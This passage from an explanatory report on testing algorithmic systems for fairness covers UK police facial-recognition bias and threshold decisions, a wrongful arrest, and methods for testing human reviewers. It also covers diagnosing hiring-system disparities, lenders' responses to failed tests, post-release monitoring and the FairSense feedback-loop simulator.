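At 0.90 the software listed nobody wrongly, but it found 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers it should have found, 91.3 per cent of the white ones and 86.9 per cent of the Black ones. These differences were statistically significant. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

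At 0.80 the false positive rate was more than 100 times as high for Black people as for white people. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself. This would happen if a single white volunteer accounted for all the false positives among white people, in which case one more or one fewer such volunteer would have changed the ratio greatly. The difference between the two rates, about 5.5 percentage points, is much better established.

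As the threshold falls, the ratio shrinks and the gap in percentage points grows. At 0.70, the Black rate is only 4.4 times the white rate, but the difference is 39 points. A pass mark based on the ratio would therefore favour the setting that produces by far the most false matches.

### Who ends up on the list

A false match harms someone in the database who looks like the unknown person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated who would come top of the list if the police searched for people in proportion to recent arrests and none of those people were in the database.

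| | Share of arrests | Share of top candidates, no threshold | Share of top candidates, threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

With the threshold, only 13 per cent of the searches return anybody, which protects every group, but white men most. In 1,000 searches, the threshold reduces the number of white men at the top of a list from 470 to about 38, and the number of Asian men from 190 to about 35. Asian men then appear at the top of a list almost as often as white men, although the police arrest nearly ten times as many white men.

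The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so each search has many more chances to produce a false match. If every additional 180,000 images carried the same independent risk, an overall false positive rate of 0.2 per cent would become about 19 per cent. The actual increase is probably smaller, since false matches tend to concentrate on certain faces, but a threshold that produces hardly any false positives in the laboratory may produce many in use.

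The mix of faces in the police database also matters, as in the earlier watchlist example. If it resembles the arrest figures, it contains far more white men than Black women, which could narrow the gap in false positives per search. But no individual Black woman in the database would be safer, because her risk depends on how easily the software confuses her with other Black women and how often the police search for a Black woman.

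### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to NPCC documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

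According to the documents, the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex, but also significantly reduces "operational effectiveness". Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database at the NPCC, said the decision to return to the lower threshold "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public, DESIblitz reported. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

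At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have removed about 10,500 potential matches, but we can't tell from the figures how many of them were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only 7 percentage points, but the test images were mostly clear and well lit. A blurred image from a security camera may get a low score even when the match is right, so the police could have lost many more correct matches. They could have checked by following up a random sample of the lost matches and counting, for each group, how many identified the right person.

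The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office has said that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software achieved this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where false positive rates differed widely between groups.

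Outsiders learned of the problem late. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, the Home Office received initial findings between March and October 2024, and ministers first heard of the bias that October. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the government published it in December. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

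### The official reply and the new algorithm

The Home Office's main defence was that people make the decisions. Officers must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other evidence before they act on it. The police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of this, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system.

The Home Office also bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, the algorithm is highly accurate at some settings, with no significant difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 (the scale is not comparable with Cognitec's), the algorithm found the right person every time and produced no false positives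 for any group.

This result is much better than the old software's, which could avoid false positives only by missing some of the people it should have found. But if the laboratory ran about as many searches as in the Cognitec test, an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.08 per cent could have produced no false positives, and the uncertainty for each group is larger. A full-size database would also raise the rate.

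Updating the software may have been an alternative to changing supplier. Cognitec told the trade press that several updates since the police's version had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

A fair algorithm can also become unfair if somebody changes its threshold. In March 2026 the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the home secretary whether the police must keep to the settings at which the new algorithm is fair (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026)). Six days later, the policing minister answered another parliamentary question by explaining that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds (Jones, *Police* (2026)). A chief constable sets one for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, balancing fairness against the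 need to find true matches. The Home Office's summary also leaves later changes to the new algorithm's settings to the police, and nothing in either statement would prevent a repeat of the 2024 decision.

In the same answer, Jones confirmed a £26 million commitment to the new system. The police were to test it in the following months before any decision on a wider roll-out. The police inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

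That month the government also announced plans for a new law on police use of facial recognition. Under the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), an independent body would monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could require the police to test any new threshold before using it.

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition on its own initiative after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The technology scans people in public as they pass a camera.

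### What human review can and cannot correct

The Home Office's defence depends on officers rejecting false matches. By the product rule, a group's rate of wrongful follow-ups is its false positive rate times the share of false matches that officers accept.

Suppose officers accept one false match in 20, whatever the person's ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people falls from 5.5 to 0.275 per cent, and the rate for white people from 0.04 to 0.002 per cent. Far fewer innocent people come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups is unchanged. To remove the gap, officers would have to accept only about one in 2,750 false matches of Black people while still accepting one in 20 of white people. If they accept a larger share of false matches for Black people than for white people, their review widens the ratio.

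The task is also difficult because the software has searched a database of 19 million faces for those that most resemble the probe. An officer who has to reject a false match is usually comparing two people who look alike.

### A wrongful arrest after a visual check

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. A facial search had matched his custody photograph to a man in security camera footage. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the police held him for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Choudhury, who has a beard, said that the man in the footage was clean-shaven and looked about 18.

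Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But in its public statement, the force denied that the arrest was unlawful or influenced by racial profiling, and said it was based on the investigating officers' own visual assessment. Either the officers independently made the same mistake as the software, or its suggestion influenced them and their check was not a separate safeguard.

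The case also shows how one error can lead to another. Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because the police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They have now taken a second photograph, which the software could also match to a stranger. An officer told him his case didn't need to be raised for wider learning because the use of facial recognition was already under review.

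### What inspectors found

The inspectorate's report of November 2026 suggests that the problem is wider than one arrest. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, lists several weaknesses:

- Some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries.
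- Some did not always look for enough other evidence before acting.
- In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.
- Some users submitted blurred images or images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

These findings weaken the official defence, since the reissued training was supposed to prevent such mistakes. Ben Russell, who leads the NPCC's work on facial recognition, responded that the police remain committed to using it ethically and proportionately.

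An inspection can establish that officers skip checks, but not whether they skip them more often for some groups. Counts of known wrongful arrests have a similar limitation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented US cases by March 2026 and notes that the people affected by such errors were mostly non-white. That pattern could come from the software, the officers, or which people the police search for. Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests went unrecorded.

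The Dutch student grant audit is better evidence that human decisions can add to a disparity, because the staff's choice of whom to visit widened the gap the risk profile had produced. Amsterdam's caseworkers also had their own biases before Smart Check. Neither case involved comparing faces, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about police officers.

### Testing the reviewers

The police could measure the effect of human review by adding test searches to operators' normal work without telling them which searches were tests. The searches would use volunteers' photographs, and some of the lists would deliberately leave out the right person. For each group, the police would count how often operators accepted a false match and how often they rejected a true one. They would stop every test case before anyone acted on it.

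If operators accept 5 per cent of false matches in one group and 10 per cent in another, a test with about 430 false matches per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The police could then multiply each group's acceptance rate by the software's false positive rate, measured at the operating threshold and on a database of realistic size, to estimate how often the whole system would misidentify an innocent person.

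The experiment should also vary what operators see. Half of them could see the faces ranked by similarity, with the software's scores, and the other half could see the same faces in random order without scores. If the first half accept more false matches, the software's ranking is influencing their judgement, and the police could hide the ranking. Investigating officers need a separate test, because they see an image that a colleague has already approved and may be less willing to reject it.

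After the software's release, the police would need to record every search, the candidates that officers rejected and the outcome of each investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, forces do not log their use of facial search. Without such records, a force cannot tell whether its officers are correcting the software's bias or adding to it.

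## What teams do when the whole system fails

The hiring product has an impact ratio of 0.71, below the pass mark of 0.80, although each of its three stages passes. Before changing anything, the employer should check whether the failure could be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 0.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 per group and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.53 to 0.95, and the employer would need more data.

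A system can also appear to fail because of a mistake in the test. Somebody should check that the group labels are right, the software ran with the intended settings and the count includes everyone who applied. The employer should then repeat the measurement on new applications, but it must not keep retesting until the system passes. If an unfair system has a 20 per cent chance of passing each test by luck, it has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three tests. The employer can avoid this by fixing the number of retests in advance and combining their results.

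### Dividing the gap between the stages

By the product rule, the system's ratio is the product of the stages' ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln 0.708 = ln 0.95 + ln 0.81 + ln 0.92

−0.345 = −0.051 − 0.211 − 0.083

When each term is divided by the total, the screening model accounts for about 15 per cent of the gap, the shortlisting model for 61 per cent and the recruiter for 24 per cent. If the other two stages stay the same, the shortlisting model's ratio must rise from 0.81 to 0.8/(0.95 × 0.92), or about 0.92.

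To reach that ratio, the model would have to shortlist 200 more people from group B. If the recruiter hired 46 per cent of them, as before, group B would have 800 hires to group A's 1,000. But the added candidates would have lower scores than those already on the shortlist, so the recruiter might hire a smaller share of them. If that share were 30 per cent, the system's ratio would be 0.77. A ratio of exactly 0.80 would also fail the strict rule on uncertainty. The measured ratio would have to be about 0.87 to pass, so the shortlisting model would need to select almost equal shares of both groups.

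The percentages are imprecise because few people reach the recruiter, whose share of the gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 per cent. They are also hard to interpret when the stages favour different groups. If one stage has a ratio of 0.60 and the next has 1.25, the overall ratio is 0.75, and the method attributes 178 per cent of the gap to the first stage and −78 per cent to the second.

A more serious limitation is that the method shows where a gap appears, which may not be where it starts. The shortlisting model evaluates only the people who pass screening, so a change in screening can create a gap in shortlisting. The method also does not work for an ad auction or a ranking that blends several scores, because these have no separate pass rates to multiply.

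### Replacing one component at a time

Teams can also locate a failure by replacing one component and rerunning the whole system on the same people. The replacement could be an earlier version of the component, or a random choice that passes the same share of people. This method also works for auctions and blended scores.

The results can differ sharply from those of the logarithm method. In the earlier example of two compulsory tests that each pass half of both groups, 50 per cent of group A but 25 per cent of group B get through, because in group A the same people pass both tests. The logarithm method attributes the whole gap to whichever test comes second. But if the tester replaces either test with a coin toss, 25 per cent of each group gets through and the gap disappears. Each test therefore seems to account for the whole gap, which suggests that the combination of the two causes it.

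The tester can divide the gap among the components by replacing them in every possible order and averaging each one's effect. Here, this method assigns half the gap to each test. It requires eight versions of the system for three components and 1,024 for ten. Replacing a recruiter also takes much more work than replacing a model, because another person has to read the applications.

### Eight possible responses

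| Response | Example | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one component | A lender retrains its credit model without one of the inputs | Some accuracy | Later stages undo the improvement |
| Tune components jointly | Google researchers retrained all three models in a recommender | Several teams must coordinate their work | A later change to one model upsets the balance |
| Correct the final output | Meta adjusted its bids for housing ads | Fewer people reached, or less accuracy | Groups become equal because one gets less, or the correction breaks the law |
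| Redesign the product | A caption program writes "healthcare worker" for both sexes | Users lose a feature | A later version brings the feature back |
| Add human review | A second underwriter rereads refused mortgage applications | Staff time and delays | Reviewers repeat the original mistakes |
| Revise the criterion | A bank sets a minimum group size for its strict rule | A new test, and some credibility | The owner chooses a rule that the system already meets |
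| Roll back | An employer restores last year's model | Improvements made since then | The old setting was less fair, as with the UK police's face-search threshold |
| Withdraw | Amsterdam shelved Smart Check | The whole investment | The process that replaces the system is no fairer |

If the system is already harming people, the owner can roll it back or withdraw it to gain time to find the cause. Before rolling back, the owner should check that the older version did better on the same measure.

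Joint tuning can spread a correction across teams so that no single team has to close the whole gap. For example, the hiring product would reach 0.80 with stage ratios of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.94. Joint tuning is also the natural response when components that are fair separately form an unfair system, as in the example of the two tests.

Adding a second review may help individuals without changing the ratio much. Suppose a second recruiter rereads every shortlisted application that the first one rejected, and hires 11 per cent of those candidates from each group. Group B's hires rise from 708 to about 800 and group A's from 1,000 to 1,110, so the ratio rises only from 0.71 to 0.72.

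Redesign can go well beyond a caption. *Fairness* uses the term "justice" for removing the original imbalance between groups or the need for a decision at all. Its examples for mortgages are reparations and public housing, which a bank's product team cannot provide.

### Why separate thresholds can be unlawful

The simplest correction to a final output is to use a different threshold for each group. Suppose the hiring product shortlists applicants from group A who score above 70 and applicants from group B who score above 66. An applicant who scores 68 is then shortlisted only if they belong to group B. This may equalize the selection rates, but the employer treats applicants with the same score differently because of their group.

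US law calls this disparate treatment, and wanting to reduce a disparity does not by itself make the practice lawful. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate based on protected characteristics.

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders deal with this problem. Many lenders keep all information about race out of model building and consider most published methods for reducing bias too legally risky. Black and colleagues think these lenders read the law too strictly.

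Some lenders compromise by training many models without data on race, then using results by group only to choose among the finished models. The same model and threshold apply to every applicant. Another lender lets its modellers check drafts with an automatic bias estimator, but limits the number of runs. Its lawyers worry that a modeller who ran the tool 150 times would be using information about race indirectly.

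For employers, even this compromise may be risky, given the Office of Legal Counsel's view of changes meant to alter the racial balance.

### Revising the criterion without moving the goalposts

Sometimes a system fails because the criterion is flawed. The bank's original mortgage rule would have rejected a system with equal outcomes because one group had only 17 applicants. That flaw didn't depend on the pilot's result, and the bank could have found it beforehand. An employer that measures 0.71 and then lowers its pass mark from 0.80 to 0.70 has no comparable reason for the change.

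If a team wants to change the acceptance rule after a system fails, the organisation should ask whether it would have made the same change if the system had passed. Someone outside the project should approve the revision, and the record should show the verdict under both rules. The system then has to meet the new rule on fresh data, because the team already knows how it performs on the old data. The organisation should also apply the new rule to systems that passed the old one.

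Teams can also check whether the organisation applies the same standard to other losses in performance. Black and colleagues heard of modellers who objected to a fairer model because a standard measure of performance changed by 0.000001. Another participant pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or even 5 per cent as it ages before they retrain it. A lender that accepts a loss of that size from ageing needs a good reason to reject a smaller one that comes with a fairer model.

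Teams can change the standard a system must meet by switching fairness measures, even if they leave the threshold alone. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model. Teams can prevent this by naming the measure before the test.

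### What lenders do after a failed test

US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about 50 years, so they have more experience of failed tests than most organisations. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at regulated lenders described a team responsible for fair lending.

After a failed test, many lenders search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most remove one input at a time and retrain. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the original's. Several engineers thought that removing single inputs no longer worked for complex models, and one had found a newer method far more effective.

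A lender may find a fairer model and still not use it. The fair lending team gives advice, but the business side decides, and an executive can keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Some lenders won't accept any loss of performance. When a lender releases a model despite a disparity, it often prepares a memo for the regulator that justifies the gap and explains why it rejected any alternatives. One lawyer's bank often did not test models built on ordinary credit data, because it expected it could justify them.

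Many lenders also hide the test results from the people who build the models, to keep protected attributes out of their work. After a failure, engineers may learn only that they have to change the model, which makes it hard to locate the fault. Some people left their jobs over this practice. A few lenders now let the same team build the best-performing model first and then test it for disparities.

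Participants said regulators' examinations motivated this work more than the threat of lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, has since removed disparate-impact liability from its credit rules. Courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself as prohibiting disparate impact, but with less pressure from examiners, lenders may do less than they did at the time of the interviews. The study also included no one from a smaller lender.

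### What software teams do

Early research found that companies tended to respond to complaints instead of looking for problems. Holstein and colleagues' 2019 study drew on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners, according to Nguyen and colleagues. It found that researchers concentrated on correcting algorithms, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting better data and with auditing systems despite knowing little about users' demographics. In 2021, Rakova and colleagues described a conflict between fairness and business goals such as deadlines.

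*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people at one South American software company who worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for the energy industry, language models for education, and facial recognition. They usually tested, adjusted the model and tested again, without a standard procedure. Data scientists led this work, and professional testers mostly helped define scenarios.

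The teams altered images, generated artificial examples of under-represented people and compared versions with A/B tests. They also relied on accuracy, precision and recall, which do not measure fairness unless someone compares them across groups. The teams paid little attention to systematic testing across components. Several people said they had not thoroughly tested what would happen if the data changed sharply, such as under different lighting.

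These interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes and took place at a single company. They illustrate well how a team can end up with improvised tests, but do not show how common this is.

A broader study suggests that some teams would struggle to establish that a system had failed. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. One initially said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80 per cent. Ten said that fairness requirements were not officially documented, and some relied on meetings to pass them on. Eight described revising requirements repeatedly as they tested the system. This can improve a vague requirement, but without a record nobody can tell whether a change improved the requirement or lowered the standard.

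Repairing a system with several models also depends on cooperation between teams. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who built recommenders at seven large technology companies in 2022. The interviewees had too little time for fairness work and lacked a common vocabulary with legal, data and fairness specialists.

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies finds that many practitioners had never tested for fairness before 2022, but that since 2023 many have described established procedures, specialised jobs and regular use of fairness toolkits. However, more than 120 of the studies mention a lack of organisational support, and practitioners at start-ups report the greatest difficulty. Most of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence that companies have changed their procedures,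 but weak evidence that their products have become fairer.

### Who owns a failure that no team caused

Each team behind the hiring product can show that its own stage passed the four-fifths rule, even though the whole system failed. Someone has to be responsible for the whole system's result, and that person needs the authority to order changes to any stage, fund them and stop the release.

Giving each stage its own target assigns some of the responsibility. If each of the three stages had a target of 0.93, the shortlisting team would know that its 0.81 was too low. Targets do not help with the two compulsory tests, because neither team has missed its target, so the system's owner must decide which test to change.

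Deng and colleagues recommend making responsibility for results explicit, appointing dedicated staff, creating a way to raise concerns, and adding checks to the reviews a product must already pass before launch. Some researchers have proposed review boards, but these are rare and often lack clear authority.

Outside suppliers make the problem harder. A supplier knows how its model works, but its customer may hold the only data on how the model affects different groups. Researchers cited in the review use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see who made earlier decisions.

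US fair lending law places the duty on the institution that grants the credit and does not cover companies that sell credit scores, so a lender is responsible for a system built around someone else's score. An employer that buys a hiring model should make sure the contract provides what it needs to diagnose a failure, including access to scores, notice of updates and the right to rerun old versions.

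### Retesting and monitoring after release

A test result covers only the version tested, so the owner should repeat the test whenever a model, a threshold, a data source or the instructions to staff change. Replaying stored applications may be enough for a software change, but new instructions for recruiters require another pilot.

Each version should meet the original pass mark, even if it is almost as fair as the previous version. If the ratio starts at 0.85 and every update lowers it by 1 per cent, it falls below 0.80 at the seventh update, although no single change would have looked serious.

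Between updates, the owner can use a service target, as companies that run online software do. A service target sets a level of performance over a fixed period, such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests within a second over 30 days. A fairness target could require an impact ratio of at least 0.80 over any 12 months. A program called a runtime monitor can calculate this ratio while the system operates and alert somebody when it crosses a limit.

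Measuring the ratio over a longer period reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drops. Suppose the hiring product now has a true ratio of 0.90, receives 10,000 applications per group each year and hires 10 per cent of group A. The monthly ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance in about one month in five, while the 12-month ratio would hardly ever do so. But if the true ratio suddenly dropped to 0.70, the 12-month ratio would take six months to reach 0.80. By then, group B would have had about 100 fewer hires than if the true ratio had stayed at 0.90.

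The employer could instead investigate after two low months in a row. About one pair of months in 20 would both be low by chance, and this rule would have a 63 per cent chance of catching the drop within the first two months. With this many false alarms, an alert should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic shutdown.

A monitor should also track the assumptions behind the acceptance test, because a change in one of them can explain a widening gap or warn of it early. The owner has to decide beforehand who receives an alert, how quickly they must respond and what process will take over if they stop the system.

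### Simulating feedback loops with FairSense

A monitor can detect a feedback loop only after the loop has begun to affect people. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding such loops at the design stage. The developer specifies a fairness measure, the possible designs and a model of how decisions change people's circumstances. In the lending example, each decision changes an applicant's credit score by a partly random amount, and the new score affects the next application.

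FairSense simulates many rounds of decisions and repeats each simulation with different random changes. One of its measures of long-term unfairness is

largest gap during the simulation − gap at the start.

A statistical model then estimates how much each design choice and each assumption about the outside world affects the result. The tool can also save time by testing only some combinations. For ten settings with two values each, 12 combinations are enough to include every pair of values, while a full test needs 1,024.

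She and colleagues tried the tool on three simulated systems:

| System | Average change in the gap | Most influential factor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, approval rates by race | Up by 3.2 percentage points | The lender's approval rule | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores, by sex | From 0.3% to 2.9% | The type of model | 97% |
| Predictive policing, by district | From 0.7% to 21.5% | How many crimes police discover outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

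The policing result suggests a practical change. Sending some officers outside the predicted hotspots could lead to more discoveries there and weaken the loop.

In the lending result, the gap grew less when the lender maximised its profit than when it equalised true positive rates. This doesn't show that pursuing profit is fairer in the long run, because the measure subtracts the gap at the start. A lender whose gap grows from 2 to 9 points would score 7, while one whose gap grows from 10 to 12 would score only 2, although its applicants face the larger gap throughout.

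The results also depend on the developer's assumptions about how people and institutions respond. If the developer tests only a narrow range of values for a factor, that factor will probably seem unimportant. The simulations are meant to show which choices and uncertainties deserve attention, not to forecast outcomes. A lender could use them to decide what to monitor, measure how much credit scores actually fall after a refusal or a default, and rerun the simulation with those figures.
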